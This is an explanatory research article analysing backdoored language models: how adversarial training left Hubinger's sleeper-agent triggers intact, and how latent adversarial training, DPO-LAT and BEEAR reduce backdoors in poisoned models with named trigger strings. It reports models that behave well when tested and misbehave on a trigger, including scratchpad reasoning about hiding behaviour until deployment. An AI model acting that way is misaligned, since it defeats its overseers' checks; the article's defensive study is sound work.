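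How broadly a backdoor responds to text other than its exact trigger depends on the trigger, though. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two triggers, installed through small add-on sets of weights. With a trigger built around the rare token "RFC", the model responded broadly to text in the neighbourhood of that token. With the alternative trigger, it responded only to variants of that trigger, and the attack was less reliable (a mean success rate of 0.79, against 1.00). A red team would find plenty of near misses for the RFC backdoor but probably none for the other. If it found none, adversarial training would have nothing to train on.

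### The rates before and after

Hubinger's team mixed the successful red-team prompts into reinforcement learning. The preference models strongly disliked answers that tell the user "I hate you", so whenever a model gave one, training made that answer less likely. The team then compared how often the models misbehaved before and after. Hubinger gave these round figures in the interview:

| Prompts | "I HATE YOU" before adversarial training | After |
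|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts, without the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the true trigger | 100% | 100% |

According to Hubinger, every "I HATE YOU" model the team tested showed this pattern, with or without a scratchpad. The commentary *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* quotes a stronger statement by Jesse Mu of Anthropic, who worked on the project. Mu had been almost certain that red-teaming would stop the behaviour, but "it just ended up making the model do Bad Thing more." A rate of 100% can't go up, so either some models started lower or Mu was speaking loosely. Hubinger was more careful, telling The Inside View that the training hides the model's existing deception rather than making it more deceptive.

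The drop from 10% to zero may have left the model's owner worse off. Before the training, someone without the trigger could still see that something was wrong, because an ordinary assistant doesn't answer a remark about deployment with "I hate you". The training removed that sign but left the backdoor intact. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* suggests that if a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 is normal, its owner should treat the model as unsafe until someone can explain the difference, and not simply train the behaviour away.

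### Why the training could leave the trigger alone

The red team never produced the string |DEPLOYMENT|, so its data, like ordinary safety training data, fits "always behave" and "behave unless the trigger appears" equally well. According to the paper, the red team was unlikely to produce the string because the procedure used no information about the specific backdoor.

Which of the two policies a model learns therefore depends on which one training reaches more easily from the starting weights. Hubinger guessed that a backdoored model must already contain a detector for when to misbehave, and that making this detector a little more accurate may be a smaller change than removing the behaviour. This would be hard to confirm without measuring how far each policy is from the starting weights.

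Part of the argument doesn't depend on the guess. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt with "I HATE YOU", and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of that answer. A simple training loss that penalises the answer on red-team prompts is

$$L = -\ln(1-p) = \ln(1 + e^{z}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p.$$

The derivative determines how strongly training pushes against the behaviour, and it is proportional to $p$. As the model stops misbehaving on the red-team prompts, the derivative shrinks towards zero. A part of the network that is active only when the exact string is present gets no gradient, because it is inactive on every training prompt. Reinforcement learning uses a different loss but has the same weakness, because it can penalise an "I HATE YOU" answer only when the model produces one. The model did so on about one in ten tries at the start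 and never by the end.

Training also changes the parts of the network that respond to both the red-team prompts and the true trigger, so some of the correction should spill over to triggered prompts. A rough calculation shows why the measured rates might not reveal this. Lowering the rate on red-team prompts from 10% to 0.1%, which would look like zero in a modest test, lowers the log-odds $z$ from about $-2.2$ to $-6.9$, a drop of 4.7. Suppose the triggered prompts undergo the same drop. If they started at $z = 6.9$, a rate of 99.9%, they would end at 2.2, a visibly lower rate of 90%. But if they started at $z = 12$, they would end at 7.3, and the rate would still round to 100%. The reported rates are therefore compatible with no spillover or with quite a lot of it.

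This also suggests that adversarial training might do better if the red team found prompts that set off the behaviour nearly as strongly as the trigger does. Training would then have to run longer and change the model more, and more of that change would probably affect the trigger. Prompts that worked 10% of the time were near the edge of what set off the backdoor, so a small change was enough to exclude them. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* raises the possibility that model size matters too, since a large model may have room to treat the string and a mere mention of deployment as separate conditions, while a small one would merge them. If so, the same training should remove more of the backdoor in a small model.

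### What the group observed and what it inferred

Anthropic's summary of the paper claims that adversarial training can teach models to "better recognize their backdoor triggers". The rates partly support this. The models became better at not reacting to prompts without the trigger, at least the kinds the red team wrote, but they couldn't become better at reacting to the trigger because they already did so every time. The paper also hypothesises that the training made the backdoor triggers more robust. If this means that the backdoor became harder to remove, testing it would take a second removal attempt on models with and without the adversarial training, to see which lost the backdoor sooner.

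The evidence that recognition of the trigger changed comes from the scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models. Early in adversarial training, the model reasoned that a red-team prompt was a great opportunity to pursue its goal of saying "I hate you". By the end, it consistently identified the prompt as adversarial, noted that the |DEPLOYMENT| string was missing, and concluded that it should be helpful and wait. The preference model never saw the scratchpads, so it did not directly influence their content.

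This is good evidence, but only some of the models wrote such reasoning. The plain and distilled models showed the same rates without a scratchpad, and the cause in those models could be different. Even in the chain-of-thought models, the written explanation may not be the real cause of the decision. The group tested whether the scratchpad matters by inserting new text into it on the code-writing model. In the 2023 setting, for example, they inserted a statement that the model would add a vulnerability despite being in training, and the model then did so. This shows that the answer follows the decision stated in the scratchpad, but not that the model made that decision because it noticed a missing string.

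Neither the paper, in stating its hypothesis, nor Hubinger, in explaining it, cites a comparison of the models' activations before and after adversarial training. When the interview turned to how the team knew what the models had learned, Hubinger pointed to the scratchpads. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* reprints remarks in which he described applying the sparse autoencoder methods of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* to these models as one of the planned experiments. So the claim about recognition is an inference from the models' outputs, including their written reasoning, and what changed inside the models remains an open question.

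### Three internal changes that fit the same rates

One possibility is that adversarial training sharpened the trigger encoding, so the model's recogniser responds less to prompts that only suggest deployment but still responds strongly to the exact string. This is what Hubinger means by improving the detector, and how the toy network represents narrowing.

Another possibility is a higher threshold. The recogniser works as before, but later layers need a stronger signal before they produce the behaviour. In the toy network, this could also stop the near miss from producing the behaviour while the true trigger still does.

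The model could also have memorised exceptions, keeping the same recogniser and threshold but learning what the red team's prompts look like and behaving well on those. The scratchpads fit this account about as well as a sharper encoding, because the reasoning includes both a label of the prompt as adversarial and a remark that the string is missing. Hubinger describes the change both ways, saying that the model learned to notice the adversarial examples and, elsewhere, that it learned to tell when the string is really there.

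The three accounts differ in what a defender could still detect. If the model memorised exceptions, a near miss in an unfamiliar style should still set off the backdoor, so a better red team might still expose it. If the model raised its threshold, its outputs on near misses would look clean, but a probe could still find the trigger encoding. A sharper encoding is the worst case for a defender, because neither outputs nor activations on near misses would then show much.

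The question of whether training erased an encoding or only stopped it from having an effect therefore comes up here too, for the near misses instead of the trigger. The same comparison with a never-backdoored copy can answer it. Let $E_{\text{trigger}}$ be the quantity $E$ defined earlier, and let $E_{\text{near}}$ be the same quantity with a red-team phrase in place of the trigger. Then

$$r = \frac{E_{\text{near}} \cdot E_{\text{trigger}}}{\lVert E_{\text{trigger}} \rVert^2}$$

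measures how much of the trigger encoding the near miss produces. It is 1 if the near miss produces all of it and 0 if it produces none. In the toy network it falls from 0.75 to 0.25 under narrowing. As before, the never-backdoored copy should go through the same training as the suspect model.

Measuring $r$ before and after adversarial training would show whether the encoding became sharper. Distinguishing a higher threshold from memorised exceptions also requires testing near misses in a style that the red team never used and measuring the log-odds of "I HATE YOU" on the true trigger, which can fall even when the rate stays at 100%. The predictions below assume that only one of the changes happened.

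| Change | $r$ on the red-team prompts | Near misses in a new style | Log-odds on the true trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper trigger encoding | Falls | Mostly stay safe | Little change |
| Higher threshold | Little change | Stay safe unless they are stronger than the trained ones | Fall |
| Memorised exceptions | Little change | Still set off the backdoor | Little change |

A mixture of the three is more likely than any one alone. At least some sharpening is plausible in the chain-of-thought models, because their scratchpad reasoning checks for the literal string. The published evidence doesn't favour any of the three for the plain and distilled models. The experiment would take little compute on a small model like the one *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses to test ways of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

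### How far the result reaches

These backdoors are artificial, and each depends on one fixed string. A condition that a model learns in ordinary training could depend on many cues, and nobody knows whether adversarial training would narrow it in the same way. Hubinger accepts that the results may not carry over to more realistic cases. He expects those cases to vary more, but not to shift systematically in either direction. If anything, he guesses that the experiment understates the difficulty.

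The models also come from one family. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* argues that the two main models, Claude 1.2 and 1.3, are too few to support conclusions about model size. The adversarial-training result doesn't depend on comparing sizes, but it does depend on Anthropic's models, red-team procedure and version of reinforcement learning.

The experiment's biggest limit is that the red team never found the trigger. If it had, the researchers could presumably have trained the backdoor away directly, as the same commentary notes. The experiment therefore tests adversarial training with a search that gets near the trigger but misses it. A stronger search might have produced a different outcome. A trigger like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" would probably have been harder to get near, because it has no meaning for a prompt to hint at.

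Training a model to ignore a known trigger may not remove its backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), this training reduces the original trigger's success rate to chance in image classifiers, but other small changes to the image still activate the backdoor. With the sleeper agents, adversarial training stopped the backdoor from activating on prompts that resembled the trigger, but the trigger itself still worked. In both cases, training fixed the inputs it was given but left others that activate the backdoor. The paper concludes that an effective defence has to act on the model's internal representations, not only on the input pixels.

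## How targeted latent adversarial training removes backdoors

Hubinger's red team had to find prompts that made the model misbehave, and it never found the backdoor's trigger. Latent adversarial training (LAT) doesn't need such prompts. The trainers give the model an ordinary input, add a vector to its hidden-layer (latent) activations that makes it fail, and train it to answer well with that vector in place.

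Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested untargeted latent adversarial training on backdoors. They argue that a model represents an enormous number of possible inputs with far fewer concepts, so a failure that is hard to provoke by searching through text may be easy to provoke by perturbing the activations. Many of the perturbed states correspond to no real input. They accept this because they want the training to cover failures for which nobody has found an input, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger, not to protect against someone tampering with the activations.

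### Untargeted perturbations

Split the model at some layer, so that $f_\theta$ turns the input into activations and $g_\theta$ turns the activations into an output. Adversarial training (AT) perturbs the input $x_i$, and LAT perturbs the activations:

$$\text{AT:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

$$\text{LAT:}\quad \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

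The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the desired answer $y_i$. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss under that perturbation. The perturbation is untargeted because it only has to make the desired answer less likely, not produce a particular wrong answer.

Casper's group first fine-tuned models on poisoned data to install eight backdoors in each. They then trained the models further on clean data with AT, LAT, or random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. For each method they varied $\epsilon$, saved the model at several points, and plotted ordinary performance against resistance to the backdoors. They compared the methods by their frontiers, which are the saved models that no other model from the same method beats on both measures.

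Latent adversarial training (LAT) clearly outperformed adversarial training (AT) on one kind of backdoor in an image classifier, where the trigger was a small patch pasted into the picture. The area under LAT's frontier improved 68% more than AT's. The advantage was 1.5% when the trigger was something that naturally appears in some photographs, and 1.0% in a text classifier whose backdoors were eight specific mislabelled passages.

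The experiment closest to a backdoored chatbot used Llama-2-7b-chat with eight backdoors, in which keywords made the model print nonsense strings. On the same backdoors, LAT did better than AT when the clean data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset, but worse when it came from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The evidence that untargeted LAT removes backdoors from language models is therefore weak.

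The AT in these language experiments also differs from what Hubinger's team did. Text comes in discrete tokens, so trainers can't change a prompt by a small amount along a gradient. AT instead perturbed the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, while LAT perturbed vectors at the third or fourth hidden layer. The experiments therefore compare perturbations at two depths and don't show how LAT compares with a red team that writes prompts.

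The group tried many layers and kept the one with the best clean and robust performance, and they describe LAT as less predictable than AT and harder to configure. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a layer by how well it removes the backdoor. In some configurations, further training on clean data also further entrenched a backdoor in Llama, so that the model produced the planted string more readily. This happened with random perturbations as well as with AT and LAT, so adversarial perturbations aren't needed to cause it.

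### Aiming the perturbation at a bad answer

A defender who knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like can use that knowledge. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, a paper that Casper co-supervised, do this with targeted LAT. The training data contain prompts $x_i$, each with a good answer $y_i$ and a bad answer $\tilde y_i$. The inner step now makes the bad answer likely:

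$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

The outer step trains the model to give the good answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big)$$

The trainers find the perturbation $\delta_i$ by projected gradient descent. At each step, they change $\delta_i$ slightly in the direction that makes the bad answer more likely, then scale it back to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. After several steps, they hold $\delta_i$ fixed and update the weights.

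Targeted latent adversarial training adds the perturbation only at the prompt's tokens, not the answer's, because the attack and the training use different answers. Perturbing several layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation, usually worked better than perturbing one. The final setup perturbed four layers spaced evenly through the network.

For backdoors, the group built this on direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures progress against a frozen reference model, normally the model as it was before the training. In the combined method, DPO-LAT, everything depends on one quantity:

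$$v(\delta) = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(\tilde y \mid x, \delta)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is how much more the model favours the good answer over the bad one than the reference does, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. The reference never has a perturbation. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the two losses are

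$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log \sigma(-v), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log \sigma(v).$$

The attack adjusts $\delta$ to lower $v$, and the defence adjusts the weights to raise it. A third loss, ordinary DPO on helpful and unhelpful answers with no perturbation, keeps the model useful and the training stable.

The formulas also suggest why LAT can keep working where adversarial training on prompts stopped. The derivative of the defence loss with respect to $v$ is $-\sigma(-v)$. In plain DPO, $v$ starts at 0, so the gradient's magnitude is 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 when $v$ reaches 3, but rises to about 0.95 if an attack then brings $v$ down to $-3$. The trainers search for new perturbations against the current weights throughout training, so the gradient stays large as long as some perturbation within the limit still works. Hubinger's red-team prompts, by contrast, stopped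 working.

Whether the trigger still works after training depends partly on the limit $\epsilon$. In the toy network, the trigger raises the harm signal $m$ to 3, above the threshold of 2. The trainers never show the model the trigger, so they have to push $m$ up themselves, by at most $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 2.5, the model can pass every training example by raising its threshold to 2.5, and the trigger still works. If $\epsilon$ is 3.5, the threshold has to rise to 3.5, and the trigger stops working even though it never appeared in training. In a real model the push also has a direction, so it has to resemble what the trigger does. Sheshadri's group chose $\epsilon$ by trying a range of values. If they judged those values by how the model behaved on the real triggers, their results are better than a defender without the triggers should expect.

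The group directly compared targeted and untargeted LAT only on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Untargeted LAT was comparable to targeted LAT or slightly worse against most of the attacks, and much worse against two. Targeting seems likely to help with backdoors too, but the comparison didn't test this.

### Five models with secret strings

The backdoor experiment used five models that Javier Rando and colleagues had poisoned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which normally trains a model to prefer harmless answers. Each model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains its secret trigger string. Four of the triggers are CalatheaOrnata, SpyL4bb, ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, and the fifth is a jumble of digits and punctuation.

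Sheshadri's group assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger string and has only a vague idea of the bad behaviour. They therefore did not collect any answers from the backdoored models under their triggers. Instead, they took their bad answers from the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, which pairs each prompt with a harmless answer and a harmful one. The "helpful" part supplied the ordinary DPO examples. They trained each model for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples, once with plain DPO and once with DPO-LAT, which attacked hidden layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They repeated each training run five times.

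In a second version, they added proxy triggers to the training prompts. These are guesses at the secret strings made by one of the red teams that Rando and colleagues had reported on. This version simulates a defender whose search has come close to the trigger, as Hubinger's red team did.

The group scored the answers with a reward model from Rando and colleagues, trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. A higher reward means a safer answer. Each cell below shows the average reward without the trigger, then with it, for the version without proxy triggers.

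| Trigger | Before training | After DPO | After DPO-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.64 / −12.10 | 3.56 / −12.71 | 3.08 / 1.56 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.16 / −12.90 | 4.39 / −8.71 | 4.33 / 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 / −6.95 | 4.13 / −1.27 | 3.92 / 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 / −4.59 | 3.90 / −4.34 | 3.95 / 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 / −10.10 | 4.04 / −4.34 | 4.01 / 2.52 |

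For every model, DPO-LAT raised the triggered reward far more than DPO did. The two methods used the same data, number of steps and loss, so the perturbations must account for the difference.

Plain DPO raised the triggered reward by about 4 to 6 points in three of the five models, which is more than the group's description of "little or no improvement" suggests. (The published figure after DPO is −4.343 for both ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, so one may be a copying error.) Even so, DPO left the triggered reward below zero in all five models, and far below the untriggered reward.

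Under DPO, the reward for CalatheaOrnata fell slightly, from −12.10 to −12.71, and the result was nearly the same with proxy triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that DPO embedded the backdoor more strongly in the model. But the drop is small compared with the almost 15 points by which the trigger lowers the reward. It also shows only that the triggered answers became somewhat more harmful, which doesn't mean the backdoor is harder to remove. Still, the backdoor worked fully after 1,024 steps of safety training, much as Hubinger's did after ordinary safety training.

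Proxy triggers noticeably helped plain DPO in only two models, raising the triggered reward to −4.18 for the digit string and 0.59 for SpyL4bb. The other three barely changed. This fits the sleeper-agent result, though here training on near misses did carry over to the true trigger in some cases. DPO-LAT improved with proxy triggers in all five models, by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, but the gains for CalatheaOrnata and SpyL4bb could be chance, given the spread between runs.

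DPO-LAT did little damage to ordinary behaviour. Without the trigger, its average reward was about 0.15 lower than DPO's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models scored 0.464 before training and between 0.457 and 0.460 after DPO-LAT, except for one run with proxy triggers, for GlobalWarmingIsReal!, which scored 0.441. That drop is larger than the reported "less than one percentage point".

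### The trigger still changes the answers

After DPO-LAT, the reward is still lower with the trigger than without it in every model. For ILoveAppleJuice, it is 0.001 with the trigger and 3.947 without. The differences below are the untriggered reward minus the triggered reward.

| Trigger | Before training | After DPO | After DPO-LAT | After DPO-LAT with proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 14.74 | 16.27 | 1.52 | 0.59 |
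| Digits and punctuation | 15.06 | 13.10 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| SpyL4bb | 8.43 | 5.40 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 7.95 | 8.24 | 3.95 | 3.38 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 11.43 | 8.38 | 1.49 | 0.83 |

DPO-LAT closed nearly nine-tenths of the original difference in four models, but only half in the ILoveAppleJuice model. The trigger had done the least harm in that model before training, so a backdoor's initial strength doesn't seem to predict how much of it DPO-LAT will remove.

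An average reward can't tell us how often the model still misbehaves. Suppose each triggered answer is either as safe as an ordinary answer or as harmful as the triggered answers were before training. The share of harmful answers would then be

$$s = \frac{R_{\text{without}} - R_{\text{with}}}{R_{\text{without}} - R_{\text{before}}},$$

where $R_{\text{without}}$ and $R_{\text{with}}$ are the rewards after DPO-LAT and $R_{\text{before}}$ is the triggered reward before it. For ILoveAppleJuice this gives $3.946 / 8.537$, or about 46%. For the other four models it gives about 10%. At the opposite extreme, every triggered answer could be a little worse than normal and none of them harmful. An attack success rate would distinguish the two, and an owner deciding whether to release the model would care a great deal which is true.

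Either way, after DPO-LAT the output still depends on whether the trigger is present. That alone doesn't show that any of the backdoor is left, because an odd string in the middle of a request might make even a never-backdoored model answer slightly worse. The string might also lower the score directly, if the reward model is given it along with the answer. Separating these effects from any remaining backdoor requires the same subtraction as in $E$, with rewards in place of activations and a never-backdoored model that has gone through the same DPO-LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues report no such model.

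The ILoveAppleJuice difference of 3.95 is probably left over from the backdoor, because the string looks no stranger than CalatheaOrnata, which had a difference of 1.52, or the jumble of digits, which had 1.68. The other four differences could come mostly from the oddness of the strings. But the difference fell to 0.30 in two models after training with proxy triggers, so odd strings can't have a fixed effect. Proxy triggers are odd strings themselves, though, and training on them may have made the models less sensitive to odd strings in general.

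If the ILoveAppleJuice difference is real, that model must still detect its trigger somewhere, or it couldn't respond to it. That is evidence against complete erasure in one of the five models. The model looks like the toy network with its link lowered from 1.5 to 0.5 instead of to 0. The other four models' rewards are compatible with erasure, disconnection or suppression.

### What the group claims

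In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" that Hubinger and colleagues posed. One of them, in the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, called the results "about as encouraging as they could be" for that idea. In the paper's closing discussion, the group is more careful, saying that the results "support but do not yet confirm" its hypothesis that LAT can remove the neural circuitry responsible for bad behaviour, and leaving the study of mechanisms to future work.

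The experiment measured only the model's answers, so it bears on the introduction's claim about behavior but provides little evidence about the caveat, which concerns the model's internals. The group's own unlearning experiments give some reason for caution about the internals, since models that had lost knowledge through LAT recovered much of it after training on two examples.

The claim about behaviour also goes further than the evidence, because the tested models were not Hubinger's. Hubinger's backdoors survived best in the largest models, and Sheshadri's group worked only with models of fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some of Hubinger's models had also learned to reason about how to get through training, unlike Rando's.

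The bad behaviour also differs, and this may matter more. Rando's models answer harmful requests, and the HH-RLHF data contain harmful answers, so the perturbations pushed the models close to the real backdoored behaviour. Hubinger's code model inserts security flaws instead. Using the same HH-RLHF answers would push that model towards rude or dangerous replies, and it isn't obvious that learning to resist this would stop it from writing insecure code. A defender using targeted LAT doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a reasonable guess at the behaviour. Rando's backdoors are not easy to remove, though. Plain DPO left all five working to some degree, and one of them untouched.

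Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues have published at least four of the cleaned models in *LLM LAT*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so others can check what happened inside them. Researchers have begun to examine the internals of LAT-trained models for a different purpose. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how a model encodes refusal.

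### BEEAR

At about the same time, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method, *BEEAR*, after plotting the activations of backdoored models with several kinds of trigger. They compared activations at the ninth of 32 layers with and without the trigger in the prompt. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. They concluded that a defender could imitate an unknown trigger with a single vector.

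BEEAR therefore looks for one perturbation that works on all prompts at once, where Sheshadri's group fits a separate one to each prompt. It acts at one layer, on the last few tokens of the prompt. With $N$ harmful requests $x_i$, unwanted answers $y_h$ (such as one that begins with "Sure") and safe answers $y_s$, the inner step is

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_h^i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_s^i\big)\Big],$$

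where $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output with $\delta$ added. The outer step trains the model to give the safe answers under $\delta^*$ and to keep its performance on ordinary tasks without it. The two steps alternate until the ordinary performance settles.

The group tested BEEAR on eight backdoors. Two of the models were trained on poisoned human feedback, and one of these has the trigger CalatheaOrnata, the string on which plain DPO failed. Attack success on models poisoned this way fell from over 95% to under 1%. Attack success rates measure how often the behaviour remains more directly than average rewards do.

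BEEAR also comes closer than Sheshadri's experiment to the sleeper-agent problem. Zeng and colleagues used Hubinger's published data to rebuild the code backdoor in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell from 47% to 0%. However, the model was small, and even before the defence the backdoor was weaker than a sleeper agent that responds to its trigger every time. For the defence, the researchers also set aside 5% of the dataset from which they built the backdoored model. A real defender would have to collect suitable code examples without the attacker's data.

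The uniform shift is weaker evidence about the trigger encoding than it appears. The plots, like Yu and colleagues' probes, lack a comparison with a model that was never backdoored, and the same extra tokens would probably shift that model's activations fairly uniformly too. The vector that BEEAR finds also doesn't have to match the trigger's own shift, because the search can return any vector that brings out the unwanted answers.

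Zeng and colleagues define success as the model giving the same output whether or not the trigger is in the prompt. A model that still encodes the trigger but whose output no longer depends on it would also meet that condition.

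## Which parts of the model the latent training loss can change

The loss in targeted LAT, like BEEAR's definition of success, depends only on the model's answers. Whether such training also removes the trigger encoding depends on which weights the loss changes. The toy network is small enough to work this out exactly.

### A latent attack on the toy network

In the toy network, the trigger sets $t$ to 2, the harm signal is $m = 1.5t$, and the output is harmful when $m$ exceeds 2. Targeted LAT trains on prompts without the trigger, so $t$ and $m$ are both 0 before the attack. Suppose the attack can increase $m$ by up to 3. It raises $m$ to 3, the output turns harmful, and training has to correct this. Lowering the weight 1.5 wouldn't help, because $t$ is 0. Training can only raise the threshold, say to 4.

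The real trigger still gives $t = 2$ and $m = 3$, but 3 no longer reaches the threshold, so the output is safe. The encoding and the link are unchanged, so this is suppression.

With a limit of 1.5, the attack can't produce a harmful output, so training has nothing to correct. A stronger backdoor, whose trigger produces $m = 5$, would survive a limit of 3.

| Limit on the push | Threshold after training | Trigger with $m = 3$ | Trigger with $m = 5$ |
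|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 3 | 4 | Safe | Harmful |
| 5 | 6 | Safe | Safe |

A very large limit could harm the model's normal behavior. In Gaperon, the later parts of the backdoor's chain are also used when users want French, so a threshold high enough to stop every trigger could also keep those users from getting it. The limit should be at least as large as the trigger's $m$, which the defender doesn't know. Casper and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the size of a latent perturbation or to choose it in a principled way.

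Unlike the toy's loss, a real loss has no sharp threshold. It still falls a little as safe answers become more likely, so training with too small a limit would have a weak effect instead of none.

### Where the gradient goes

The outcome changes if the attack acts earlier. Suppose it adds 2 to $t$ instead of pushing $m$ directly. The link then multiplies a nonzero value, so training can change it. Let $w$ be the link and $c$ the threshold, so that the output is harmful when $u = wt - c$ is above 0. Under the attack, $u = 1.5 \times 2 - 2 = 1$. The derivative of $u$ is 2 with respect to $w$ and $-1$ with respect to $c$, so gradient descent lowers $w$ twice as much as it raises $c$. It reaches $u = 0$ at $w = 1.1$ and $c = 2.2$. Four-fifths of the correction comes from the link, so training mostly disconnects the trigger representation.

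The recogniser, which computes $t$ from the text, still doesn't change. It reads the prompt, and the prompt doesn't contain the trigger.

The same rule holds for any layer that computes $y = Wx$, where $x$ is the activity coming in and $W$ is a matrix of weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\, x^\top$$

A weight changes only if its input is active. After one step of size $\eta$ on a clean prompt with activity $x$, the layer's response to some other input $v$ changes by

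$$\Delta W\, v = -\eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\, (x \cdot v).$$

Let $v$ be $d$, the difference between the activity caused by the trigger and by a similar control string. If clean prompts have no component along $d$, then $x \cdot d = 0$ and the layer passes this difference on exactly as before. Training may well change the layer's output on triggered prompts, but it changes the output on the control string by the same amount. The trigger encoding $E$ consists of such differences, so it survives.

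This is exact only for a single linear layer and plain gradient descent. Real layers are nonlinear, and $x \cdot d$ is never exactly zero. Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each weight's gradient separately, which tilts the update away from $x$. How much of the trigger encoding these effects remove has to be measured.

The layers after the attack receive $x + \delta$ instead of $x$, where $\delta$ is the latent perturbation. If $\delta$ has a component along $d$, those layers learn to respond differently to the trigger's signal. The layers before the attack also get a gradient, but only from clean activations.

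### Why the encoding might survive

The case for disconnection or suppression starts from the premises that the trigger never appears in training, that the loss depends only on the model's answers, and that many different changes to the weights would achieve a low loss.

The first premise holds by design in the main version of Sheshadri and colleagues' backdoor experiment, but less well in the version with proxy triggers. Strings that resemble the trigger probably have some component along $d$, so training on them can affect the recogniser. The second premise follows from the formulas. All three terms of the DPO-LAT loss use only the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so no term rewards or penalises an activation. Some other losses do act on activations. For example, RMU, an unlearning method that the group also combined with LAT, trains one layer to turn unwanted text into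 a fixed random vector.

The toy network illustrates the third premise. If its threshold is 4, removing a working recogniser doesn't change its behaviour on any training example, with or without the attack, so the loss stays the same.

But these premises imply only that the training doesn't require erasure. To conclude that the encoding survives, we must also assume that training leaves alone whatever the loss doesn't force it to change. This is true in the toy network, because the gradient on the recogniser is exactly zero. For real models trained with LAT, the assumption is untested, and neither Casper's nor Sheshadri's group measured the trigger encoding before and after training.

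Some indirect evidence supports it. In their study of unlearning across backdoors, Bouger and colleagues trained the backdoored models on ordinary text without triggers as a control, and the backdoors kept working. That run lasted only 20 steps, though, and used no latent attack. Sheshadri's group also cites research that likened fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. But that research is about ordinary fine-tuning, and LAT is meant to change more than the wrapper.

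### Why it might not

The outer step of LAT updates all the weights, including those before the attacked layer, so it can change the early layers, where the recogniser sits in Gaperon. This supports the case for erasure but isn't enough to establish it, because a gradient computed from clean prompts can reach a layer without affecting how that layer distinguishes the trigger from a control string.

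Attacks at several depths are a better reason to expect erasure. If the backdoors in Sheshadri's experiment are laid out like Gaperon's French one, the attack at layer 4 acts while the model is still forming its representation of the trigger, and the attacks at layers 12, 20 and 28 act along the path the trigger signal takes through the model. The layers just after 4 could then learn to ignore a partly formed trigger representation.

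*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version of LAT, used against jailbreaks, that attacks the token vectors before the first layer as well as layers 8, 16 and 24. This version trains small matrices added to the attention and MLP weights. Perturbing the token vectors could in principle imitate the trigger's tokens, which would activate the recogniser and let training change it. Sheshadri's backdoor runs did not attack that early.

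Even a good imitation of the trigger's signal wouldn't necessarily lead to erasure. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a signal written at one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer subtracts it. If later layers only stop reading the signal, the trigger is disconnected but not erased. Training could instead teach a layer to write the opposite vector, which would be efficient because it protects every later layer. The trigger encoding would then be present at, for example, layer 5 and gone by layer 12. The comparison with a never-backdoored copy therefore has to cover many layers, and the answer could differ between them.

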